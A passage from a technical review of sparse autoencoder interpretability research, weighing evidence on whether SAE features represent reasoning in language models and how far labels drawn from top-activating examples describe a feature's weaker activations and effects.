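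|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Token-driven | at least 71% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 64–71% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 56–64% |
| Below 0.2 | Context-dependent | below 56% |

(The last column assumes normally distributed values, so it is only a rough guide for SAE features.)

The figure of 45% to 90% combines the first three classes. The minimum effect for the "weakly token-driven" class is small, since chance alone would give 50%. The average effects were much larger, with the best method giving an average d between 0.52 and 1.47, depending on the configuration.

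The abstract gives the range of 45% to 90% for 22 configurations, but some results in the appendix fall outside it. Two configurations with Gemma 2 models reached only 43%. Two others, which ranked the candidates by AUROC or by how often they were active, reached 95% and 96%. (The January version of the paper gave 59% to 94% for the main experiments.)

The results for the additional models show how much the answer depends on the model:

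| Model and collection | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent | Average d at selection | Average d after injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, s1K | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, General Inquiry | 26% | 17% | 24% | 33% | 1.02 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, s1K | 8% | 9% | 29% | 54% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B, General Inquiry | 6% | 4% | 33% | 57% | 0.76 | 0.29 |
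| Gemma 2 2B, s1K | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 2B, General Inquiry | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% | 0.60 | 0.21 |

In the Gemma 2 models, inserting words had less than half the effect that had made the features candidates, and most of the features that responded did so only weakly. Calling these features "driven by tokens" would be an exaggeration. Ma and colleagues agree that the Gemma 2 features rely less on individual words, but point out that this doesn't make them reasoning features.

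For many other concepts, firing on the moved words wouldn't count against the interpretation. Inserting "Golden Gate Bridge" into a recipe adds a mention of the bridge, and a good bridge feature should respond to it. This result counts against a reasoning feature only because adding three words to a web page doesn't turn it into an argument.

### Does it matter where the words go?

The classification also takes a maximum, because a feature that responds to any one of the eight methods counts as token-driven, even if the other seven have no effect on it. The class therefore doesn't show whether the words activate the feature in general or only in one arrangement. This is a bigger problem than chance. With 500 passages per group, an unresponsive feature would exceed 0.2 in at least one of eight attempts less than 1% of the time.

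Ma and colleagues report the best method for each feature in one configuration, Gemma 3 12B at layer 22 with s1K. Placing the words at the start worked best for 69.7% of the features. They conclude that the presence of the words is usually enough, and that keeping their usual neighbours adds little.

There are other possible explanations. The model's states at the start of a text are often unusual, and some features respond to position. The researchers truncated the reasoning passages to 64 tokens, so the passages probably came from the beginnings of solutions, and some candidates may be features for opening phrases. Words at the start can also influence the state at every later token. If a passage begins with "Okay, so", the model may process the rest differently, and the feature may peak on a later token instead of the inserted words.

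The comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the baseline passages contain no inserted words. Inserting three unrelated words at the start would show how much of the effect comes from inserting any words there. Recording the position of each peak would show whether the inserted words themselves activate the feature.

### How closely does injected text resemble reasoning?

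For the same configuration, Ma and colleagues compared the size of the activations in the three kinds of text:

| Text | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, unchanged | 416.5 | 26.2 | 1,366.8 |
| No reasoning, words inserted | 549.8 | 68.5 | 1,971.5 |
| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 | 2,010.3 |

Inserting words closes 94% of the gap with reasoning text in the mean and the 90th percentile, but only 36% in the median, which is still less than half its value on reasoning text. They describe the injected text as reaching parity with reasoning text, which is true of the mean and the 90th percentile but not of the median.

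The mean is far above the median because a few very large values dominate it. Inserting words reproduces these large values well, but something else in the reasoning passages seems to raise the more typical values. It could be reasoning, but it could also be other vocabulary, a formal style or the subject, none of which three inserted words would bring into a web page.

### Sufficient is not the same as necessary

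If inserted words activate a feature, then the words are sufficient in that setting. The feature may still respond to other things. Four simple kinds of feature show what the test can and can't distinguish:

| Feature responds to | Reasoning that includes the words | Words inserted, no reasoning | Reasoning without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words only | active | active | inactive |
| Reasoning only | active | inactive | active |
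| Either one | active | active | active |
| Only both together | active | inactive | inactive |

In the middle column, which shows the token injection results, a feature that responds only to the words looks the same as one that responds to either the words or reasoning. Distinguishing them requires testing on reasoning that avoids the words. Ma and colleagues ran this test only on features that had not responded to injection. For most of their candidates, they therefore showed that these features can fire without reasoning, but not that reasoning has no effect on them.

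The paper's checks with AUROC and the frequency ratio don't test features selected without the maximum, because those rankings also start from the maximum. This matters especially for the injection results, because selecting by the maximum favours features with strong peaks, which a few strong words are most likely to activate.

### Do a few words account for most of the activation?

Ma and colleagues also calculated the share of a feature's total activation that falls on the 30 tokens where its average activation is highest. If this share, the token concentration, was above 0.5, they called the feature highly dependent on tokens. Depending on the configuration, 30% to 52% of the candidates were above this threshold for s1K and 63% to 78% for General Inquiry.

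The set of features with the higher average concentration usually had the smaller average injection effect. In all seven combinations of model and layer, the General Inquiry features had a higher average concentration than the s1K features, and in six of the seven they had a smaller average injection effect. The s1K features in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B had the lowest average concentration of any configuration (0.40) but one of the three largest injection effects (1.40).

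Concentration and injection effect evidently measure different things. A feature that responds to hundreds of words, any of which raises its maximum when inserted, would have low concentration and a high injection effect. Another feature might be active on only a few words, and only in phrases such as "First, I need to". Its concentration would be high, but inserting the words separately might do nothing. High concentration is therefore weak evidence that a word alone is enough to activate the feature. Concentration also depends partly on how often a feature is active, since one that fires only a few dozen times can fire on at most a few dozen different words.

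### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues gave the context-dependent features a second test. They sampled up to 20 from each configuration and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to look for evidence that the features did not represent reasoning. Each search had up to ten rounds:

1. Gemini reads the feature's top-activating examples and proposes what the feature responds to.
2. Gemini writes five texts that fit the proposal but contain no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the reasoning examples that avoid the pattern.
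3. The researchers run these texts through the model being studied and record the feature's maximum on each.
4. They count a text without reasoning as a false positive above 50% of the feature's highest value on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase as a false negative below 5%.

The search stops when it has three false positives and three false negatives. Gemini then writes a final interpretation and classifies the feature as a reasoning feature or a confound, meaning something that merely accompanies reasoning.

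None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations or the 117 tested in the three additional models met the criteria for reasoning. Gemini's interpretations mostly mention formal academic style, phrases for planning or introducing a task, and technical vocabulary.

Few features could survive a full search, so the count of zero is less impressive than it looks. Suppose a feature has a 90% chance of responding correctly to each text of either kind, independently. Gemini would write 50 texts of each kind in ten rounds, and the chance of finding at least three errors on each kind would be about 79%.

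The speed of the searches is better evidence. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75% of these searches ended within two rounds. A feature that was right 90% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of failing that quickly, so most of the tested features must have been wrong on much more than 10% of Gemini's texts. Those texts are deliberately difficult, so the features may make fewer errors in ordinary use.

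The published examples vary in quality. Feature 1123 in Gemma 3 4B is a good counterexample. It was strongly active on a passage working out that a problem about Jane, who has 7 stickers and gives 4 away, requires subtraction. Gemini's paraphrase kept the problem and this reasoning but dropped the first person and words such as "initially", and the feature's activation fell below the 5% limit.

The evidence on feature 13118 is less clear. One of its top examples multiplies 63 by 400 in two steps, but the paraphrase that seems to correspond to it contains no calculation, only a statement that shortcuts make large multiplications easier. The paraphrasing may have removed the reasoning along with the wording, in which case a reasoning feature would be expected to stay inactive.

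The same feature was strongly active on a text about packing china, in which the writer plans to wrap the plates separately and then cushion the cups. Ma and colleagues count this as text without reasoning, but some people would call it practical reasoning because the writer works out steps towards a goal. On that view, the example is evidence against the feature representing mathematical reasoning, but the feature could still represent planning.

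### ReasonScore

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion about reasoning features. Their main experiments use the same DeepSeek model as Ma and colleagues, at the same layer and with an SAE of the same size (65,536 features).

Galichin and colleagues deliberately chose features by vocabulary. They noticed that reasoning models often use words such as "maybe", "but" and "wait", and hypothesised that these words mark moments when the model is reasoning. To find such words, they compared DeepSeek-R1's solutions with reference solutions to the same problems. They took the words that R1 used much more often, removed those common in books, and selected ten that express uncertainty, reflection or exploration.

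Their ReasonScore compares a feature's average activation near these words with its average elsewhere. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it. For feature i,

ReasonScoreᵢ = [μᵢ(near) / Σⱼ μⱼ(near)] × Hᵢ^0.7 − μᵢ(elsewhere) / Σⱼ μⱼ(elsewhere)

μᵢ is the average activation, and dividing by the sum over all features j gives the feature's share of the total. The entropy factor Hᵢ measures how evenly the activation near reasoning words is spread over the ten words. It is 1 if the feature is equally active near all of them and 0 if it is active near only one.

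This factor removes the simplest false candidates. A feature active near only the word "wait" has H = 0, so its score can't be above zero. If a feature is equally active near two of the ten words, H is 0.30 and the factor reduces the first term to 43% of its value. With five words, the factor reduces it to 78%. A feature for hesitant vocabulary in general could still score very highly.

ReasonScore doesn't use the maximum over tokens, so objections to the maximum don't apply to it. Its weakness is that the ten words and the supposed reasoning always occur together in the data, so the score includes no comparison where only one is present.

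Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46. The activity of these features fitted uncertainty, exploration or reflection in various reasoning tasks, and the features also made related words more likely. They excluded the rest because the activation patterns were too ambiguous to classify with confidence.

### Can steering settle the question?

Galichin and colleagues' main argument is that these features influence how well the model reasons. They steered the model by adding a feature's direction dᵢ to the internal state h while it wrote its answers:

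h′ = h + 2 × (feature i's maximum activation) × dᵢ

They first measured the effect of all 46 features on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference or reduced it slightly, and eight reduced it by up to four points. They took the best nine, plus one that shortened the answers, and tested these ten on three benchmarks. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. These are some of the results, with majority voting over four answers and the average length in thousands of tokens:

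| Steering | AIME 2024 | Length | MATH-500 | Length | GPQA Diamond | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 12.4 | 93.2% | 3.9 | 50.0% | 7.9 |
| Feature 4395 | 56.7% | 14.7 | 95.4% | 4.1 | 52.0% | 8.5 |
| Feature 16778 | 56.7% | 14.1 | 94.0% | 4.7 | 51.0% | 9.0 |
| Feature 61104 | 66.7% | 12.0 | 95.0% | 3.6 | 53.0% | 7.5 |
| Feature 3942 | 56.7% | 11.1 | 93.0% | 3.4 | 46.5% | 6.7 |

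The gains of 2.2% in performance and 20.5% in length reported in the abstract come from different features. Feature 4395 gave the larger gain on MATH-500 with answers only 5% longer, while feature 16778 gave the longer answers and a gain of 0.8 points. Feature 61104 had the largest gain on AIME but made answers shorter on all three benchmarks, so longer reasoning can't explain its success.

The gains on MATH-500 are probably too high, because the researchers used the same benchmark to pick the features. The AIME and GPQA results don't have this problem, and the six published features from the best nine all improved both scores. But the largest AIME gain amounts to four problems out of 30, and most of the other gains amount to one or two. The results table has no row for unrelated features steered at the same strength, so it doesn't show how unusual such gains are.

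Ma and colleagues object that even if steering a feature really improves a model's performance, that wouldn't show that the feature represents reasoning. Steering a feature for "wait" makes the model more likely to write "wait", and the model may then go back and check its work. The feature would be useful because of what the model already does after that word. They cite earlier research in which simple changes to a model's wording and output length raised its benchmark scores.

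Ma and colleagues ran a small steering test of their own. They took the three features with the highest Cohen's d on s1K in layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B and also added twice the maximum activation. The conference abstract describes the changes as minimal, but the January version reported some large drops. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% for the three features. On AIME, it fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% for two features and stayed the same for the third. These results don't refute Galichin and colleagues' findings, because the features and the model are different. Ma and colleagues treat the test as supplementary evidence.

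The strength of the steering is a problem for both studies, because adding twice a feature's maximum activation pushes the state far outside the range the feature normally produces. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied how this can affect an experiment, using a feature that is active when Gemma 2 2B reads about people or things it doesn't know. Strong steering made the model decline to answer questions, as earlier researchers had found, but setting the feature to values that occur in ordinary text barely changed the model's behaviour.

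Che and Li recommend copying a feature's value from a text that shows some behaviour into a matching text that doesn't, and the reverse. When they did this with a set of 147 features for matching verbs to singular and plural subjects, these naturally occurring values reproduced much of the model's behaviour. A similar experiment on reasoning features would be better evidence than steering at twice the maximum, but it would test whether the model uses a feature, not whether "reasoning" is the right name for it.

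Some uses of steering don't require a feature's name to be right. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a method that finds features that make a reasoning strategy's keywords more likely, then ranks them by how well they control the strategy. Steering with the selected features moved models from wrong lines of reasoning to correct ones and raised accuracy by seven percentage points. A feature that represents only the keywords could be enough for this.

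### Are the features specific to reasoning models?

Galichin and colleagues also have evidence that is harder to explain by vocabulary alone. They trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, a base model not trained in reasoning, then continued training the SAE with different combinations of model and text. They counted a reasoning feature as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any feature in the new SAE (1 means the same direction).

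| Model and text at the last stage | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning text | 4% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning text | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

The third row matters most because the base model processed reasoning text there, which gave the SAE plenty of examples of "wait" and "maybe". If the 46 features only detected such words, we would expect many of them to appear in that row too.

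The result may partly reflect how Galichin and colleagues matched features. Reasoning training could rotate the direction that represents a word, so that the same word feature no longer reaches a similarity of 0.7. They acknowledge this, and note that the method missed at least 40% of the features even with the right model and the right text. Still, the difference between 4% and 51% is large and suggests that these features depend on something the model learned during reasoning training. That could be a reasoning process or a new way of using the same words.

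### What Ma and colleagues claim

Ma and colleagues' conclusion is narrower than their paper's title might suggest. Their results concern the idea that one feature represents reasoning and nothing else. They explicitly allow that a feature could respond both to a word and to some aspect of reasoning, and that reasoning could be spread over many features.

There seems to be no published reply to the paper, and ICML's page for it has no reviews. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) later found similar problems with another behaviour. It studied SAE features that predict when Gemma 3 will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, using each feature's maximum activation over the question or the answer options. Many of these features also tracked the prompt's format, the order of the answers or the topic. In an error detector adapted from earlier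 work, 95.5% of the features failed the study's screening for such artifacts.

That percentage needs context because the screening is relative. A feature fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any of four kinds of artifact, so 59% of all features would fail even in a single setting if the four rankings were unrelated. The intervention results are easier to interpret. Changing the features that passed the screening shifted the model's preferences more than changing random features did, but it rarely corrected an answer, and the direction of the shift varied with the prompt format.

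The two groups disagree about reasoning features partly because they studied different features. Ma and colleagues selected candidates by maximum activation, whereas Galichin and colleagues used average activation near reasoning words and then inspected the results by hand. Applying both of Ma and colleagues' tests to the 46 hand-picked features would be a more direct check. The results on paraphrases would be more informative than those on inserted words, because features chosen for their activity near ten words will probably respond when those words are inserted.

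## Do the strongest examples show what a feature means at lower activations?

The strongest examples often show only part of what a feature means at lower activations. A label based on them usually fits the feature's strong activations but tends to fit less well as the activation falls. It can also be wrong about which other texts will activate the feature, and it doesn't directly show how the feature affects the model's output.

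These limits also apply to Ma and colleagues' token injection and search for counterexamples, since both start from strong activations.

### How a feature gets its label

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the features of many SAEs, has a typical method for labelling features from their top-activating examples, called *np_max-act*. It prompts a language model with each peak token and the 24 tokens around it to get a short description.

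The labels tend to be very short. Of 20 recent ones on the method's page, 15 are a single word or number, such as "office", "many" or "so". One feature is labeled "Bro", but the passage shown with it begins with the name "Brooks", so the feature may respond to a piece of a word rather than to slang. Three features in different layers of Llama 3.1 8B share the label "cute".

The labelling model receives only a small part of the evidence. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, it has 1,000 activations in a dataset of 10 million tokens, and its top 20 examples are 2% of them. The labelling model doesn't receive the other 98%, the text outside each window, or any text on which the feature stayed inactive.

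If a feature's highest activation in the dataset is 10, its label comes from passages with values near 10. The feature's maximum in another text may be 0.5. A researcher who applies the label to that text assumes the feature means the same thing at 0.5 as at 10.

### One neuron, three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early warning about top examples. It studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. BERT puts a special token at the start of each sentence, and the study used the state at that token to represent the whole sentence. Each neuron therefore had one value per sentence, so the study took no maximum over tokens.

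They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and read the ten sentences with the highest value for each neuron. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in every collection, but never the same one:

- Among questions from the website Quora, its top sentences asked about the meaning of songs.
- Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date.
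- Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

To find out how common this was, two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random selection. The researchers also included top tens for random directions in the model's state, which don't correspond to any neuron.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
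|---|---|---|
| Highest values for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. (This average may come from fewer than 25 neurons. The paper refers to 25 neurons, but its counts for the separate collections also add up to 25, so it seems to be counting sets of sentences.)

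The random directions produced patterns as often as the neurons did, so a clear theme in a neuron's top ten examples is weak evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent the theme.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar states. The sentences at the far end of any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours, and neighbours often share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the group of neighbours at the far end differs between collections. The evidence for these separate regions is that a simple linear classifier could tell the collections apart with high accuracy.

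When the researchers looked at the whole range of activation values, they found that some neurons did have a stable relationship with particular words. They divided the sentences into five activation levels and counted how often each word occurred at each level. The word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the levels for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four collections. If the order of the levels were random, this would happen for 1.7% of pairs in one collection and almost never in all four.

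SAE features should be less vulnerable to this illusion. A BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, so every collection has a top ten, even one with no relevant sentences. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, so an unsuitable collection may produce no examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average of 15% of features per layer in a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B never activated on 10 million tokens of web text. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated.

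Labels from the two datasets scored about equally well in the tests. These scores don't show whether individual features received the same label from both datasets, which is the comparison that exposed the problem in BERT.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, a dispute arose about the weak activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues had used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the text matched the feature's label at about 1,000 activations. The text matched closely at all the strong activations, but less closely as the activations got weaker.

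Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why weaker activations may fit a feature's label less well. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, or the feature might respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE could also be imperfect, or the label slightly wrong. They are not very concerned, because they expect very weak activations to mean little and the largest ones to influence the model's behaviour most.

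*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post by a researcher who had worked on SAEs, objects to naming features after their strongest examples, and compares this to calling water "the drowning liquid". Judging by eye from Anthropic's graph, the post estimates that the Golden Gate Bridge label fits fewer than 10% of that feature's activations. According to Anthropic's own ratings, the text at the median activation was "irrelevant" to the bridge.

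The estimate of 10% is rough, but both sides accept that the label fits strong activations much better than weak ones. They disagree about how much the weak ones matter. A reader who commented on the post agreed that researchers shouldn't interpret features by their highest activations. However, the reader pointed out that removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones, and proposed weighting each activation by its size:

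weighted share = (sum of activations on the concept) / (sum of all activations)

This can change the answer a lot. Suppose a feature activates on 1,000 tokens, with a value of 8 on the 80 that refer to the bridge and 0.5 on the other 920.

| Measure | Bridge | Other text | Bridge's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of activations | 80 | 920 | 8% |
| Sum of activations | 640 | 460 | 58% |
| Sum of squared activations | 5,120 | 230 | 96% |

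The last row shows roughly how much less accurately the SAE would rebuild the model's states without those activations. So the label fits 8% of this feature's activations, but those activations account for nearly all of the feature's contribution to the rebuilt states.

Which share matters depends on what the researcher wants to do. Anthropic built a demonstration model, Golden Gate Claude, by setting the feature far above its normal range, so only the meaning of strong activations mattered. For detection, weaker activations matter too. The post gives the example of shutting down an AI whenever a "code error" feature fires, which would cause many false alarms because the feature also fires on other things. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors.

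The same problem affects Jiang and colleagues' yes-or-no version of the maximum. For a feature like the invented one, most of the yeses could be wrong, though Jiang and colleagues reduce the risk by using random phrases for labelling.

### Labels from the whole range of activations

Paulo and colleagues tested whether including weaker examples improves the labels. For each feature, they gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and asked it for a label. The excerpts were either the strongest ones, a random selection of those that activated the feature, or equal numbers from several activation levels.

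They then scored the labels for more than 500 features, each on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. The activating passages came in equal numbers from ten levels of activation. In the detection test, a language model uses the label to judge which passages activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. The embedding test measures how well the label works as a search query for finding activating passages.

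| Examples used for the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each level | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The differences between these median scores are small. With each of the three methods, scores for the middle half of the features span about 0.2, so the score depends much more on the feature than on how the examples were chosen. The strongest examples even gave the best results on the embedding test.

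The difference at low activations is larger than the medians suggest. Labels from the strongest examples were better at rejecting passages that didn't activate the feature, but worse at recognising passages that activated it weakly. These effects partly cancel out when the test has equal numbers of both kinds of passage. Labels from the whole range of activations also lost accuracy at the weakest levels, but less. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test limited to the strongest activations would not have shown this.

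One of their features shows how a label based on the strongest examples can be too narrow. That label described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. The label based on examples from the whole activation range also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. It scored 0.93 on detection, against 0.74 for the narrower label. These words all share the letters "buff", so the feature may respond to that word fragment and happen to activate most strongly on "buffer".

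For another feature, the strongest examples gave the better label. It described food, often leftovers, and scored 0.89 on detection. The random examples gave a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing. A score of 0.89 on 200 passages means 22 errors, so even if all of them were on activating passages, the food label was right about 78 of those 100. Only ten of the 100 came from each activation level, so the label must also have worked at levels far below the strongest.

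Weaker examples can correct a label that is too narrow, but they can also hide a pattern that is obvious in the strongest ones. A sensible approach would be to write one label with the weaker examples and one without, then test both across the activation range. This wouldn't help with features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context, which Paulo and colleagues expect their method to describe badly. Features for extended reasoning, if they exist, could be among these.

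*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests for comparing SAEs. As a compromise, it bases each label on the strongest passages and some "importance-weighted" ones, which are chosen with probability proportional to their activation. For the invented bridge feature, importance weighting would select the bridge 58% of the time, compared with 8% if every activation were equally likely to be chosen.

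The test of the label uses 14 passages: two of the strongest, two importance-weighted and ten random. A sparse feature will be inactive on most of the random passages, so the test usually includes only about four that activate it, and those are skewed towards strong activations. If the feature is inactive on all ten random passages, a judge who always answered "inactive" would be right 71% of the time. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a label fits a feature's low activations.

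Karvonen and colleagues found that the scores generally rose as the SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. This was true for all seven types of SAE they trained, although tests of this kind have often not shown clear differences between types. Larger SAEs may get better labels because their features are narrower and their strongest examples have a more obvious theme.

### Texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature

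A label can accurately describe every text that activates a feature and still mislead, because the feature may be inactive on other texts that the label describes equally well. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words beginning with S that might activate on 95% of such words and miss the rest for no obvious reason. This can happen through feature absorption, in which a more specific feature activates instead on some of the words. Top-activating examples can't reveal the missed words, since the feature is active on every example.

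Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test for these gaps:

1. They collected 15 short excerpts for each feature, ten with the highest activations and five importance-weighted.
2. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to write ten new texts with the same properties.
3. They ran the new texts through the original model and counted how many activated the feature.

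The feature's sensitivity is the share that did. GPT-4.1 mini received only the excerpts and no label, so a badly written label can't explain a low score.

The main results are for an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. With only ten texts per feature, some low scores are bound to be due to chance, but most are not. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.87, chance would put only about seven of the 1,347 at 0.5 or below.

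A score could also be low because GPT-4.1 mini wrote unsuitable texts. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed human annotators 62 of the texts that had failed to activate the feature, mixed with real activating examples and unrelated texts. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real examples "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, and rated only one failed text "unrelated". People reading the examples would therefore have expected most of the failed texts to activate the feature.

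For most of the features tested, the strongest examples were a good guide to which similar texts would activate them. But Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. To be tested, a feature needed at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, and at least 90% of its excerpts had to activate it again after being cut to about 20 tokens. These conditions exclude rare features and many that need a longer context, so the results give little information about features that might respond to an argument developed over a whole page.

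Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Making an SAE larger seems to improve the labels but also cause the features to miss more of the text where they should activate.

The test counts any activation above zero as a success. It can show that a feature misses texts it should respond to, but not whether its weak activations mean the same thing as its strong ones.

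### Labels based on a feature's effects

Researchers can also label a feature by the words it makes the model more likely to produce. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words associated with reputation. They couldn't find a simple description of the texts that activate it, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. Labelling this feature from its top examples would miss its effect on the model's output.

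Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two such methods. The simpler one, VocabProj, compares the feature's direction d with the matrix W that the model uses to turn its final state into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W · LayerNorm(d)

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before this step. The feature most directly promotes the tokens with the highest scores, and a language model writes a label based on the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The other method, TokenChange, raises the feature's activation while the model reads some text and records which tokens' scores change most.

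VocabProj has an advantage for weak activations. A feature with activation f adds f × d to the rebuilt state, so a change in activation changes the size of what it adds but not the direction. The texts that activate a feature may be about bridges at an activation of 8 and about something else at 0.5, but the feature's direct effect favours the same words at both. This is only an approximation, because later layers can change the overall effect.

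Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two tests to compare these labels with labels from top-activating examples. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five texts that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The researchers took the feature's maximum activation over tokens in each text, and the label passed if the average of these maximums was higher for the first five texts. They chose the maximum because a feature can reasonably respond to a single token.

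A single high maximum can determine the result of this test. If the maxima are 9, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on the five texts that should activate the feature, and 1 on each text that should not, the averages are 1.8 and 1. The label therefore passes, even though the feature was inactive on four of the five texts that should have activated it.

For the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature and with two random features. A language model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so a random guess had a one-in-three chance of being correct.

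Each kind of label did better on the test closer to the information it was made from. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, labels from top examples passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj labels. For one group of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, VocabProj labels passed the output test 56.5% of the time, compared with 49.2% for labels from top examples. Combining the methods improved the Gemma results by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

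The researchers also compared the two labels by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the labels were similar, and in 13% they had no clear connection. In 23%, the output label was a more general version of the other. In the remaining 23%, the labels described different aspects of the feature that made more sense together. For example, one feature is active mainly in sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Only the two labels together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

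Labels based on output can also help with features that have no top examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never activated on Neuronpedia's data and used the features' output words to write new prompts. These prompts activated 576 of the features. For 423 of them, a two-token prompt was enough, made up of the beginning-of-text marker and one other token.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe features from the weights of the SAE and the language model, without running any text through either. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they found a feature that promotes "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust", and another that promotes "your" and its equivalents in other languages. A third promotes "ex", "exh" and "exc", which have only their spelling in common.

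About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models that Liu and Deng studied promote a coherent group of words like these, though the exact share depends on thresholds they chose. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost zero in the early layers to more than half in the last layer, so output words are a poor guide to what its early features do. Other features seem to influence where the model attends, and a list of promoted words may not describe them at all.

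Liu and Deng checked the word predictions by deleting features one at a time. Deleting a feature changed the score of its top word more than deleting a comparison feature did in 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

These measurements come from the text on which each feature activated most strongly. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the activation, an activation at a tenth of the maximum would change the word's score by about 0.08 to 0.71, and its odds by a factor of about 1.08 to 2. Repeating the deletions on texts with weak activations would test this estimate.

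## Do features measured over whole passages capture different concepts?

Features measured over whole passages capture different concepts to some extent. SAEs trained on whole passages learn more features for properties such as tone, subject or whether an answer is wrong, and fewer for single words. It is less clear whether these features depend on meaning or on wording that runs through the passage. One study tested this by changing the words, but it chose many of those words because they activated token-level features.

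### Averaging before or after encoding

Averaging can come before or after the SAE encodes the model's internal states. In *ActivationReasoning*, Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025) average after encoding by default to score a whole text. Their example is a woman who says "Well, that went well" after a fourth failed selfie. No single word in her remark is sarcastic, so they look for sarcasm in the average.

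The two orders give different answers because an SAE sets small values to zero. Until that step, a feature's value is just a weighted sum of the numbers in the state plus a constant, so averaging the states averages these values as well. Suppose an SAE keeps values of 2.5 or more and sets anything smaller to zero. Here are two invented features on a passage of four tokens:

| Feature | Values before the cut-off | Maximum | Encode, then average | Average, then encode |
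|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Steady | 4, 2, 4, 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Averaging the activations gives both features a value of 2. If the researcher averages the states first, the brief feature disappears and the steady one rises to 3, because its weaker tokens now count too. (With a plain ReLU, averaging first can lower a feature's value but never raise it.)

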